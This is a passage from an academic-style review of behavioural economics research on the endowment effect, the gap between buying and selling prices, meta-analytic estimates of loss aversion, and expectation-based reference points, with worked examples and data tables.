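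Isoni and colleagues suggested that the mug gap may also have been missing because participants had received a fee for turning up, and buyers may spend such money more freely than their own. Plott and Zeiler answered that nobody had tested this by adding a fee to the original 1990 procedure. The Arizona experiments give some evidence against this explanation. Participants there had earned between $8.75 and $44.50 in an earlier task, but the amount had no detectable effect on their prices, and the gap was still there.

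Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, then failed to reproduce the central result. They used the training and the paid practice rounds, and sellers still valued the mug more highly than buyers did. The gap also appeared among participants who had never made a dominated choice in the lottery tasks, meaning a choice that another available answer was sure to match or beat. This is strong evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause, though it does not explain why the mug gap disappeared in two other studies.

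Plott and Zeiler (2005) made a similar case against the mug-and-chocolate exchange in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, a draft of an article published in 2007. They suspected that participants took the procedure as a hint about which item was better. A student who thinks the experimenter picked the mug for them may assume it is the more valuable item, or may see it as a gift that would be rude to return. Plott and Zeiler varied how participants acquired the item and how they stated their choice. When they removed all the suspected influences, the reluctance to trade disappeared, although participants owned the item in every version.

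According to O'Donoghue and Sprenger, defenders of loss aversion replied that the new procedures weakened the feeling of possession, so that participants no longer counted the item as theirs when they chose. The reference point would then be having neither item, and the model would predict no reluctance to trade. This reply is coherent, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because defenders can always say that an experimenter who found no effect moved the reference point by accident. The reply needs independent evidence of where the reference point lies, which later experiments sought by varying what participants expected to take home.

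### Trading experience

A seller in a classroom experiment has owned a mug for only a few minutes and may never have sold one before. John List instead studied people at a sports card show, some of whom traded for a living. O'Donoghue and Sprenger summarise two of his studies, from 2003 and 2004, which compared professional dealers with experienced and inexperienced collectors. Inexperienced collectors were clearly reluctant to give up what they had just received, experienced collectors were less reluctant, and dealers did not seem reluctant at all. The pattern held for sports memorabilia and for mugs and chocolate bars, which the dealers did not normally sell.

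Experience might teach people that reluctance to trade is a mistake. It might also change what they count as a loss, if regular traders see any new object as something to pass on. Kahneman and colleagues expected no reluctance to trade goods held for resale, so the dealers' behaviour with sports cards does not contradict them. The dealers' behaviour with mugs is more informative because it suggests that their readiness to trade extends to things they could use themselves. However, comparing dealers with collectors cannot show that trading caused the difference, because people who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers.

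The repeated rounds in the 1990 experiments produced no such change, but four or five rounds in one session are not much experience. Other researchers had reported that repetition reduced the gap. Kahneman and colleagues re-examined one of these studies, in which people named prices for tasting a bitter liquid. The final difference was not statistically significant, but the median selling price was still 2.6 times the median buying price. Matching the final bids would have produced nine trades, while the standard model predicted sixteen.

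Franciosi and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Jason Shogren and others repeatedly auctioned mugs and chocolate bars, with the winner paying the second-highest bid. By the last three of ten rounds, average selling prices for mugs were only 5 to 8 per cent above buying prices. Franciosi and colleagues accept this result but note that trade could still fall short of predictions. Shops also sell close substitutes for mugs and chocolate bars. An owner who can easily buy an identical mug loses little by selling one, so reluctance to sell should be stronger for a flat or a ticket to a sold-out match.

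### Ownership without loss

Owners might ask more for an object than buyers offer because giving it up hurts, or because owning it makes them like it more. The usual comparison of buyers and sellers cannot separate these explanations, since every seller both owns the object and is about to lose it. In *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?*, Shu added people who already owned a mug and priced a second one. They were not giving up their own mug, so loss aversion would not lead them to value another mug more than people without one would.

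Ninety students took part, in four groups:

| Group | Mugs at the start | Priced | Mean price per mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 0 | one mug | $2.47 |
| Sellers | 1 | the mug they had | $4.26 |
| Owners | 1 | a second mug | $4.52 |
| Buyers of a pair | 0 | two mugs together | $2.22 |

Owners valued a second mug about as highly as sellers valued their first, and much more highly than buyers valued one. This was not because people like to have a matching pair, since the fourth group, who had no mug, would not pay extra for two. Owners and sellers also rated the mug as more attractive than buyers did. The buyers were in effect choosers, since they decided between receiving a mug and receiving cash. Under the gain-loss model, owners should have given about the same price as buyers, or a slightly lower one, because a second mug is usually less useful than the first.

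In another experiment, Shu asked 78 students to set prices on behalf of future participants. Students who had a mug chose an average of $4.61, and those without one chose $3.56. Whether they were acting for a buyer or a seller made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against loss aversion, because none of these students would personally give anything up. Shu notes that the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect loss aversion.

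*Bad riddance or good rubbish?* (Morewedge, Shu and colleagues, 2009) concluded that ownership, not loss aversion, causes the endowment effect. According to Big Think's summary of the second experiment, brokers for buyers and brokers for sellers agreed on the price of a mug, but brokers on both sides traded at higher prices when they themselves owned an identical one.

Suppose owning a good multiplies its intrinsic value v by a. Sellers then ask av, while choosers and buyers both value the good at v. These are the same prices as when loss aversion applies to goods but not to money, with a in place of k, so the loss of trade is also the same. This account fits experiment 6 well, but it fits experiment 7 and the Arizona results, in which choosers valued the mug at about 1.75 times what buyers would pay, only if owning money also raises its value. The two accounts differ more sharply about someone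 who wants another unit. If Ana already has a parking space, mere ownership raises her bid for a second one, but loss aversion does not.

Another explanation is that people want to avoid bad deals. A student who values a mug at $2 but knows that shops charge $6 may refuse to sell it for $3. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reports that Weaver and Frederick repeatedly found no gap between buying and selling prices when people's own valuation equalled what they took to be the market price. In the blog's own survey, which used a hypothetical scenario, 82.5 per cent of respondents endorsed at least one reason related to avoiding a bad deal, and far fewer endorsed loss aversion. The median asking prices in the 1990 experiments were close to the shop price of a mug, which is consistent with this explanation. But it does not easily explain Knetsch's exchange experiment. The mug cost $4.95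 and the chocolate about $6, so mug owners who cared about getting a good deal should have wanted to swap.

### Tickets, houses and shares

Kahneman and colleagues suggested a test outside the laboratory, using the lottery by which Wimbledon allocates some of its tickets. In the standard model, if tickets are easy to buy and sell, a fan who wins a ticket should be no more likely to attend than an equally keen fan who wins the same value in cash. Kahneman and colleagues predicted instead that many winners would go to the match and turn down offers higher than the most they would have paid for a ticket.

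A lottery makes a good test because chance alone decides who wins. Ordinary sales of houses and shares do not assign ownership at random, but Kahneman and colleagues saw signs of a similar reluctance to sell in both. When house prices fall, fewer houses sell and they stay on the market longer. Shares that have fallen in price trade less than shares that have risen, although tax considerations would suggest the opposite.

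These owners seem to measure losses from an earlier price to which they feel entitled. Someone who bought a share at £100 may refuse to sell it at £80 but gladly sell it at £120. This differs from the mug experiments, where the loss was the mug itself.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe a 1998 study by Odean, who found that small investors were more inclined to sell shares that had gained than shares that had lost, and that several standard explanations did not fit. It is unclear whether loss aversion is the reason. Investors who feel a gain or loss only when they sell, and who care less about the future than the present, would behave this way even if they weighted gains and losses equally (λ = 1), because they would rather enjoy a gain now and put off a loss. The share evidence therefore supports a reference point more clearly than it supports a heavier weight on losses.

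## How large loss aversion is

Researchers measure the extra weight on losses in two main ways. One is to offer people mixed gambles, which can bring either a gain or a loss, and see which ones they refuse. The other is to compare WTA with WTP, as in the mug experiments. Researchers call the result λ in both cases, but the two numbers are on different scales.

### Gambles and prices

Suppose someone is only just willing to accept an even chance of winning G or losing L. If we ignore diminishing sensitivity and decision weights, the gain must balance the loss weighted by λ, so λ = G/L. A person who needs a possible gain of at least £15 to risk losing £10 has a λ of 1.5.

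This number corresponds to k in the gain-loss model. If a person with k = 1.5 prices a mug and feels spending as a loss, their WTA/WTP ratio is k², or 2.25. Their λ in Koszegi and Rabin's form with η = 1 is 2. The same degree of loss aversion can therefore be reported as 1.5, 2 or 2.25.

Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2021), in *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, measured both kinds of loss aversion in the same people. They asked 660 customers of a German car manufacturer to price a miniature model car. Of these, 300 stated either a selling price or a buying price. The other 360 stated both, before learning whether they would own the car. These 360 also accepted or refused six coin tosses, each with a gain of €6 and a loss of between €2 and €7.

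Among the customers who stated one price, the mean was €5.79 for sellers and €2.89 for buyers, a ratio of 2.00. Gächter and colleagues could calculate individual ratios for 310 of the customers who stated both prices. The mean ratio was 2.12 and the median 1.73, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.21 and 2.56. The ratio was above 1 for 82 per cent of these customers, exactly 1 for 6 per cent and below 1 for 12 per cent.

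The coin tosses gave lower figures. The median participant would risk losing €4 but not €5 for an equal chance of winning €6. This puts the break-even loss at about €4.50 and λ at 6/4.5, or about 1.33. About 71 per cent refused a toss that would win or lose them €6.

Gächter and colleagues suggested, but did not establish, that the two medians differ because the coin tosses measure loss aversion for money only, while the prices measure it for both money and the car. Under this explanation, the gain-loss model predicts a WTA/WTP of 1.78 if k is 1.33, close to the observed median of 1.73. The match is partly luck, because under other assumptions about curvature and decision weights, the median from the coin tosses ranges from 1.15 to 1.50, which would predict a price ratio from 1.32 to 2.25.

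### Pooled estimates

Many models in finance still use the 1992 estimate of 2.25, which came from 25 students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles, reported between 1992 and 2017. Their average λ is 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. They gave more weight to precise estimates and allowed for similarities between estimates from the same article.

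That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual studies vary far more. In the 2021 draft of *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the standard deviation of λ across papers is about 0.74. The draft fits a skewed (log-normal) distribution, under which 95 per cent of papers would have a λ between about 0.9 and 3.8. The design differences that Brown and colleagues could record, such as the type of reward or participant, explained only 14 per cent of the variation between estimates.

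Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a much lower average of 1.31 in a meta-analysis that they circulated in 2018 and published in 2024. They included only published experiments that used mixed gambles and whose raw data they could obtain, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to every dataset. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) reports that only six of the 19 estimates were significantly above 1.

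The two meta-analyses differ in coverage and method. Brown and colleagues included field data, surveys and game shows, and took each λ as the original researchers had calculated it. The method of calculation can make a large difference. In the 85 cases where they had both the mean and the median of participants' individual λs, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few participants with very high values pull up a mean. The other meta-analysis avoided such inconsistencies by fitting one model to raw data, but needing raw data limited it to a small and possibly unusual set of studies.

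Selective publication could also raise the averages if researchers leave estimates of λ below 1 unpublished. Brown and colleagues found that λ was about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, correcting for it would lower their average only to about 1.7.

Other pooled estimates lie between 1.31 and 1.955. Neumann and Böckenholt's 2014 meta-analysis of 109 estimates from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. In *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025) reanalysed ten datasets in which 686 people made more than 140,000 choices about even-chance gambles. Their average is 1.54, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.96.

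Brown and colleagues left out studies that measured WTA and WTP without setting out to estimate λ. Reviews of such studies report much larger numbers. Horowitz and McConnell's 2002 review of 45 studies found a mean WTA/WTP ratio of about 7, and Tunçel and Hammitt's 2014 meta-analysis of 76 studies found a geometric mean of about 3.3. A few very large ratios raise a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean. Ratios tend to be highest for things that people cannot buy in a shop, such as clean air, and lower for ordinary private goods.

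A ratio of 3.3 implies a k of about 1.8, and a ratio of 7 implies about 2.6. Both values may reflect more than loss aversion, because mere ownership and wanting to avoid a bad deal can also widen the price gap. For a good with no close substitute, even an agent without loss aversion may ask for much more than it could afford to pay.

### Small stakes and the design of the questions

In 2019 Yechiam re-examined the early studies of gains and losses, including the evidence in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article. Yechiam concluded that people had often overweighted very large losses but not smaller ones, and that later writers had overstated the findings. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) summarises a broader argument by Gal and Rucker. In their view, people may keep what they have out of inertia, and refusing a risky bet is evidence of loss aversion only under certain conditions,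 such as when the stakes are material.

Inertia could explain why Knetsch's students kept the mug or chocolate they started with. It explains the model car prices less well, because the customers who stated both prices did not yet know whether they would own the car and so had no current position to stick to.

The design of the coin tosses can also exaggerate loss aversion. Ert and Erev found in 2013 that people appear more loss-averse when refusing a gamble is the status quo, and when they see the gamble alongside more attractive ones. Zeif and Yechiam add that a typical list of gambles can make random answers look loss-averse. In one such list, every gamble offered an even chance of winning $100, and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. Most of these losses are far below the gain, so a person who refuses gambles at random looks very loss-averse. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that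 random answers would give an average λ of about 3.5.

They then altered the lists, with about 400 online participants in each study. With a gain of $6 and losses that increased down the list, the average λ was 1.59. Shuffling the order lowered it to 1.32. When the losses were also spread evenly around the gain, from $4 to $8, it fell to 0.92. The stakes made a large difference to how many people accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same hypothetical sum:

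| Sum to win or lose | Accepted |
|---|---|
| $6 | 51% |
| $10 | 64% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $40 | 35% |
| $100 | 34% |

When Zeif and Yechiam offered the $6 gamble for real money, about 69 per cent of participants accepted it. They had first received $8 to cover any losses. If they did not yet count the $8 as their own, losing any of it would not have felt like a loss, as in the bonus problems. That could explain why they did not avoid the gamble, but not why most preferred it.

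*Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports λ between 1.25 and 1.45 and, if anything, slightly lower at high stakes. The results therefore conflict on whether small stakes remove loss aversion. The estimates are closer for larger sums, with Zeif and Yechiam's average at 1.54 for stakes around $100.

The range of gambles people see may affect their measured loss aversion as much as the size of the stakes does. In one of Abburu and colleagues' datasets, gains and losses both ran from 50 to 500, and fewer than 1 per cent of participants had a λ of 1 or below. In another, gains ran from 10 to 100 and losses from 60 to 150, and 49 per cent did. Abburu and colleagues relate such differences to stake size, but losses in the second dataset were also usually larger than gains.

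Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart argued in 2015 that loss aversion can disappear or even reverse when the range of gains and losses changes. André and De Langhe (2021) replied that the pattern was not evidence of this, because the 2015 study estimated λ from different gambles in each condition, so the estimates were not comparable. Walasek and Stewart accepted that this was a problem, but found that people's willingness to accept the same gambles still depended on which other gambles they saw.

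### Differences between people

If loss aversion is a stable trait, people with a large gap between WTA and WTP should also refuse more gambles. Gächter and colleagues found this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Customers who accepted all six coin tosses had an average price ratio of 1.05, while the six customers who refused them all had an average of 6.22. Gächter and colleagues argue that confusion would be unlikely to produce such similar results in two different tasks.

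Zeif and Yechiam point out that both tasks used lists in increasing order, so someone who treats such a list as a test with one best answer could look loss-averse in both. They repeated the comparison with shuffled, balanced gambles and a lottery ticket as the good. Sellers' prices were 1.73 times buyers' prices on average, but λ from the gambles was 0.91, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.16.

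However, participants priced the ticket oddly high. It gave a 1 per cent chance of 20 experimental dollars, so its average value was 0.20, but the mean buying price was 2.47 and the mean selling price was 4.28. Many participants may have misunderstood the ticket or chosen a price near the middle of the list, and such errors would weaken any correlation.

Chapman and colleagues, whose 2017 study Gächter and colleagues discuss, found only a weak correlation between people's WTA and WTP for lotteries. This looks awkward for loss aversion, but the gain-loss model does not require a strong correlation. Since WTA is kv and WTP is v/k,

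ln WTA = ln v + ln k
ln WTP = ln v − ln k

A person with a high v states two high prices, but a person with a high k states a high selling price and a low buying price. If v and k are independent across people, the correlation between the two logarithms is

(Var(ln v) − Var(ln k)) / (Var(ln v) + Var(ln k))

In the standard model, k is 1 for everyone and the correlation is perfect. It falls to zero when people differ as much in k as in v. People probably differ less in how they value a lottery with stated odds than in how much they like a model car, so a weaker correlation for lotteries is unsurprising. Chapman and colleagues also found that people with larger price gaps were no more averse to losses in risky choices, which is harder to reconcile with a single trait.

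Part of the difficulty is that one person's λ is hard to measure. In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart make this argument about the most common type of experiment. Abburu and colleagues applied four statistical methods to the same choices. Within each dataset, the methods gave similar medians, but about 30 per cent of participants were loss-averse according to some methods and not others.

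Personal characteristics don't reliably predict loss aversion either. Gächter and colleagues found more loss aversion among older and richer customers and less among the better educated. In their companion surveys of 17,360 Americans, the results for age and education held, but people with higher incomes were less loss-averse. Zeif and Yechiam found little or no relation between age and loss aversion. Gupta and Mukherjee, in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*, pooled seven studies and found a small overall effect of age, but the result depended on whether they treated age as a number or as a set of groups.

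### Mistakes in place of preferences

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, doubts that refusing a mixed gamble expresses a dislike of losses at all. In one task, participants chose between $0 and a set of 100 boxes, half containing a loss of $10 and half a gain of X. In the lottery version, one random box determined the payment. In the "mirror" version, participants received the average of all the boxes for certain. With X at $14, the mirror pays $2, so anyone who prefers $0 is making a mistake.

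Participants still demanded too high an X in the mirrors, much as in the lotteries, and those who did so in one tended to do so in the other. Oprea concludes that much apparent loss aversion comes from the difficulty of combining several amounts into one value.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly but the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Data Colada reports that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance.

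Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the effect remains among the error-free participants if one looks at the mean instead of the median. Both claims can be true, because most people who understood the task may have valued the mirrors correctly while a minority erred in the same direction. In that case mistakes inflate measured λ but do not account for all of it, because Banki and colleagues found significantly more loss aversion in lotteries than in mirrors among participants who were more likely to have understood. Errors in averaging the boxes also cannot explain why a student keeps a mug instead of swapping it for chocolate, since that choice involves no averaging.

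### What a modeller can assume

The evidence supports a distribution of loss aversion better than a single value. A log-normal distribution for k, with a median of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.28 for ln k, fits the model car prices well. Under this distribution, the middle half of people have a k between about 1.1 and 1.6, and 17 per cent have a k of 1 or less, compared with 18 per cent in the data. Some of the observed spread must be measurement error, so true differences between people are probably smaller.

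The spread of k across traders can matter more than its average. When values range evenly from £3 to £7 and every trader has a k of 1.5, a market reaches only 4 per cent of the trade that the standard model predicts. If instead half the owners and half the non-owners have a k of 1 and the others have a k of 2, the average is still 1.5, but trade rises to 50 per cent of the standard level. This is because traders with a k of 2 stay out, while the others trade among themselves as the standard model predicts.

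People with a k below 1 feel a gain more than an equal loss, so if their reference point moves after each trade, they will swap two equally good items back and forth forever. A modeller can avoid this by keeping the reference point fixed or by treating values below 1 as measurement error and setting them to 1.

Average loss aversion is uncertain enough to change a model's predictions. The table shows predictions for the mug market with each of three pooled estimates used as k for all traders, assuming that buyers feel spending as a loss.

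| Source of k | k | WTA/WTP | λ if η = 1 | Share of standard trade, values £0 to £10 | Share of standard trade, values £2 to £8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss aversion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 1.72 | 1.62 | 74% | 56% |
| Abburu and colleagues | 1.54 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 59% | 32% |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 41% | 2% |

With values between £2 and £8, one published average implies that more than half of the standard trade still takes place, while another implies that almost none does. A modeller should therefore report results for k from 1 to about 2, and state whether any λ comes from gambles, price ratios or Koszegi and Rabin's formula.

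## What agents take as their reference point

Predictions about trade and satisfaction depend on where the reference point lies as well as on k. The examples so far have mostly used the endowment, but agents may count gains and losses from something else. Suppose Carla lives in flat B. Her landlord tells her to expect flat A in the next reassignment, but she ends up staying in B. Her intrinsic utilities are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. If she compares flats as wholes, with η = 1 and λ = 2, her utility from staying in B depends on the comparison she makes:

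| Carla compares B with | Reference flat | Gain or loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| her current flat | B | none | 0.7 |
| the flat she expected | A | loss of 0.3 | 0.1 |
| the flat she feels her long tenancy entitles her to | A | loss of 0.3 | 0.1 |
| the flat that similar tenants received | C | gain of 0.7 | 1.4 |

In the standard model, B is worth 0.7 to her in every row. With gain-loss utility, the reference point changes how satisfied she is with B but not how she ranks the flats, because she compares them as wholes.

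O'Donoghue and Sprenger list reference points that economists have used in applied work, including a taxi driver's target for the day's earnings, a zero balance on a tax return, par on a golf hole and the price an owner paid for an asset. A personal goal can also be a reference point. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, repeats a 1999 example in which Sally aims for 31 sit-ups and Trish for 39. Both stop exhausted at 35, which pleases Sally but disappoints Trish. People also judge outcomes by comparison with others, as in the court case over unequal flat improvements, though O'Donoghue and Sprenger treat aversion to inequality as a separate family of models.

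People probably do not all use the same reference point. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) estimated which ones their subjects used when choosing between gambles for large stakes. The most common were the status quo and a security level, which is the most a person can guarantee by choosing the option with the best worst case. Twenty per cent of subjects used an expectations-based reference point.

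### Expectations as the reference point

Koszegi and Rabin propose that people's reference point is what they recently expected to get. In most experiments on the endowment effect, this is hard to distinguish from using the endowment as the reference point, because someone who has just received a mug plausibly expects to keep it. The two reference points differ when people expect a change. An employee who was confident of a 10 per cent pay rise may feel a rise of 5 per cent as a loss. A shopper who planned to buy shoes at the marked price doesn't feel the payment as a loss, but does feel a loss if the shoes cost more than expected or have sold out.

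An agent may be unsure what it will get, so the model takes the whole distribution of expected outcomes as the reference point. If the agent expected outcome r₁ with probability q₁, r₂ with probability q₂ and so on, its utility from receiving x is

q₁u(x | r₁) + q₂u(x | r₂) + …

where u(x | r) is intrinsic utility plus gain-loss utility, as before. Suppose Carla expected A or C with equal probability and receives B. Half of her comparison is a gain of 0.7 over C, and the other half is a loss of 0.3 against A, which counts double. Her utility is 0.7 + 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.75. Models of disappointment from the 1980s compare the outcome only with the average of what the agent expected. With the same η and λ, Carla would then feel a gain of 0.2 over the average of 0.5, and her utility would be 0.9. If x is itself uncertain, the agent also averages over the possible values of x.

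O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe a 2015 experiment by Sprenger that favours the whole distribution over the average as the reference point. His subjects made a series of choices, including one between $10 for certain and an even chance of $30 or nothing. When the $10 stayed fixed throughout the series and the gamble varied, 54 per cent preferred the $10 in this choice. When the gamble stayed fixed and the certain amount varied, only 32 per cent did. If people measure gains and losses from a gamble, a certain amount also brings both, which makes it less appealing. The test depends on people using whichever option stays fixed as their reference point.

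### Expectations that match behaviour

Koszegi and Rabin require that agents correctly predict their own behaviour, because if agents could expect anything, the theory would explain very little. A plan is a personal equilibrium if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else when the time comes.

Suppose Ana owns a mug worth 4 to her and can swap it for a pen worth 5. She compares mugs and pens separately, with η = 1 and λ = 2.

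| Ana expects to | Utility if she keeps the mug | Utility if she swaps | She therefore |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the mug | 4 | 5 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 2 | keeps it |
| swap | 4 + 4 − 2 × 5 = −2 | 5 | swaps |

Both plans are personal equilibria because expecting to keep the mug makes her reluctant to give it up, and expecting to swap makes her reluctant to miss out on the pen. This happens whenever neither item is worth more than k times the other, where k is 1.5 in this example.

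Since Ana can choose her plan, Koszegi and Rabin suggest that she picks the personal equilibrium with the highest utility, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. Keeping the mug as planned gives her 4 and swapping as planned gives her 5, so she plans to swap and does. If she had started with the pen, she would have kept it. She ends up with the item of higher intrinsic value from either starting point, as in the standard model, so she shows no endowment effect even though her λ is 2.

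The same reasoning applies to sales. An owner who values a mug at £6 and expects to keep it will not sell for less than £9. If she expects to sell it at a particular price, she will go through with the sale as long as that price is at least £4, because keeping the mug would mean losing money she had counted on.

Personal equilibrium can still produce an endowment effect if owners tend to plan on having the good and non-owners don't. But the model does not explain why they would make these plans, and O'Donoghue and Sprenger find this account not entirely satisfying.

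When the price is uncertain, the chance of a lower price can stop someone from buying. Suppose Ben values a mug at £6, with the same η and λ. If he knows that the price will be £8.80, buying is a personal equilibrium, although not his preferred one. If he expects £8.80 or £6.50 with equal probability, the only personal equilibrium is never to buy, even though neither price is higher than before. The chance of paying £6.50 makes paying £8.80 feel like a loss. Once he no longer expects to buy at £8.80, he is less attached to the mug and will not pay £6.50 either. The chance of a lower price can also make him buy. If he knows that the price will be £5, not buying is a personal equilibrium. If £5 and £3 are equally likely, he is sure to buy at £3, and the resulting attachment makes him buy at £5 as well.

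Some choices, such as buying insurance, take effect long after the agent makes them. By the time the outcome arrives, the agent has come to expect what it chose. In a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, the agent therefore evaluates each option against the expectations that option would create, and chooses the best one. The chosen option need not be a personal equilibrium, because the agent cannot change its mind later.

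This can lead to strange choices. With η = 1 and λ = 2.5, an agent prefers a certain $10 to a gamble that pays $10 with 90 per cent probability and $20 with 10 per cent probability. The gamble averages $11, but the prospect of missing the $20 gives it a net gain-loss utility of −1.35, leaving a total of 9.65. A personal equilibrium excludes this choice, since an agent who expected $10 would take a chance of $20 at no cost.

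### Experiments that vary expectations

The chance that a swap will go through should affect whether people want it if their reference point is what they expect to have, but not if it is their endowment. Experimenters have varied this chance by sometimes blocking swaps that owners ask for, and by sometimes forcing swaps on owners who want to keep their item. The table shows how high the ratio of the pen's value to the mug's must be for a mug owner to choose to swap, when η = 1 and λ = 2.

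| Conditions | Reference point is the endowment | Preferred personal equilibrium | Choice-acclimating equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| free choice | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% chance that a swap is blocked | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 90% chance that a swap is blocked | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19 |
| 50% chance of a forced swap | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When the experimenter will probably block a swap of the mug for a pen, the mug's owner expects to leave with it whatever she chooses, and becomes attached to it. When she may have to swap anyway, she cannot count on keeping the mug and becomes attached to the pen, so the endowment effect should reverse.

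Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, found evidence that people take their expectations as their reference point. They gave 45 participants a mug and tossed a coin to decide whether each would have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Of those with the 10 per cent chance, 77 per cent chose to keep the mug, compared with 44 per cent of those with the 90 per cent chance. A second experiment, on how much people would accept for an item, also supported this view, and a later replication of that experiment found a marginally significant effect.

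Heffetz and List (2011) report in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* that Ericson and Fuster got the opposite result with another 63 participants, of whom 38 and 71 per cent respectively kept the mug. These participants did not see a coin toss, so they may have taken the odds as a hint about what the items were worth.

Heffetz and List removed ownership from their experiment. Each of 102 participants had a mug and a pen in front of them, and a coin toss assigned them one of the two. Some participants had a 99 per cent chance of receiving the assigned item regardless of their choice, and the others had only a 1 per cent chance. In a quiz to check that they understood the odds, 92 per cent answered both questions correctly at the first attempt. If expectations create attachment, the coin toss should have influenced choices much more in the 99 per cent group.

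Overall, 80 per cent of participants assigned the mug by the coin toss chose the mug, compared with 67 per cent of those assigned the pen. The gap was 8 percentage points in the 99 per cent group and 17 points in the 1 per cent group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further experiment with 434 participants found no strong effect of either the coin toss or expectations. The published version, *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), concludes that merely assigning an item can affect choices, but that expectations do not play a large role.

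These experiments do not directly contradict Ericson and Fuster, whose participants already owned the mug. Expectations may strengthen an attachment that began with ownership but be unable to create one on their own. Even so, if expectations alone set the reference point, they should have had an effect in both designs.

In *Randomizing Endowments*, Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019) used forced exchange in market experiments with 930 participants. Any chance of a forced exchange should have pushed willingness to pay (WTP) above willingness to accept (WTA), and a higher chance should have widened the gap. In the ordinary condition, WTA was about 50 per cent above WTP. In two of the three experiments, the gaps were of similar size across a range of probabilities, and the endowment effect never reversed. The other showed changes in the predicted direction. Cerulli-Harms and colleagues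 describe the support as tentative and sensitive to small changes in the design.

Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, tested whether people who understand a probability still need time to absorb it before it shapes their reference point. Before choosing, participants rolled a die 18 times to experience a one-in-six chance. After this, behaviour moved in the predicted direction in an exchange experiment that had previously found no effect of expectations. The same treatment made no difference in an experiment on paid effort, so the need for time to absorb probabilities does not explain all the conflicting results.

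### When people respond in opposite directions

These tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse. The predictions reverse for someone who feels gains more strongly than equal losses (λ below 1). With λ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of a forced swap, a mug owner in choice-acclimating equilibrium would swap only for a pen worth at least 1.67 times the mug. The average effect across both types could be close to zero even if expectations affect everyone.

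*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,024 participants in Bonn. Each participant first received one of two objects and rated both, which gave an estimate of their λ. Each then received one of two different objects and could swap it. Some sessions had no forced swaps, and the others had a 50 per cent chance of one.

On average the forced swaps made no difference, and about 38 per cent chose to swap in both conditions. But the effect depended strongly on λ. The fitted shares who chose to swap were:

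| Estimated λ | No forced swaps | 50% chance of a forced swap | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 28% | −23 |
| 1 | 44% | 32% | −12 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 36% | −1 |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| 2.5 | 23% | 44% | +21 |

Even if some participants with a high estimated λ simply liked the first object they received, that would not explain the pattern, because the later choice involved different objects assigned at random. A reference point fixed at the endowment does not explain it either, since the chance of a forced swap should then have had no effect at any λ.

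The results do not fit the theory exactly. The effect should change sign at λ = 1, but it changes at about 1.5. Overestimating everyone's λ would produce this shift, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how people rate objects. In sessions without forced swaps, participants with a higher λ swapped less. Personal equilibrium allows this, but choice-acclimating equilibrium does not predict it. Differences in λ and in the chance of a forced swap together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in choices.

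Campos-Mercade and colleagues also studied effort, by having 500 participants in San Diego transcribe blurry Greek text. Participants had a 50 per cent chance of earning 20 cents per task. Otherwise they received either $20 or nothing, regardless of how many tasks they completed. Raising the chance of the $20 from 5 to 45 per cent did not change the reward for effort, so it should not affect a standard agent. Participants nevertheless offered about 26 per cent more effort at the higher chance, and the increase was larger for those with a higher λ. Participants with a λ below 1 should have reduced their effort, but on average they increased it slightly.

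The λ in this experiment came from earlier effort choices. A λ estimated from the same people's choices between lotteries did not predict their response, and the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.09. Lottery choices may therefore be a poor way to measure tenants' loss aversion when predicting how they will react to a reassignment.

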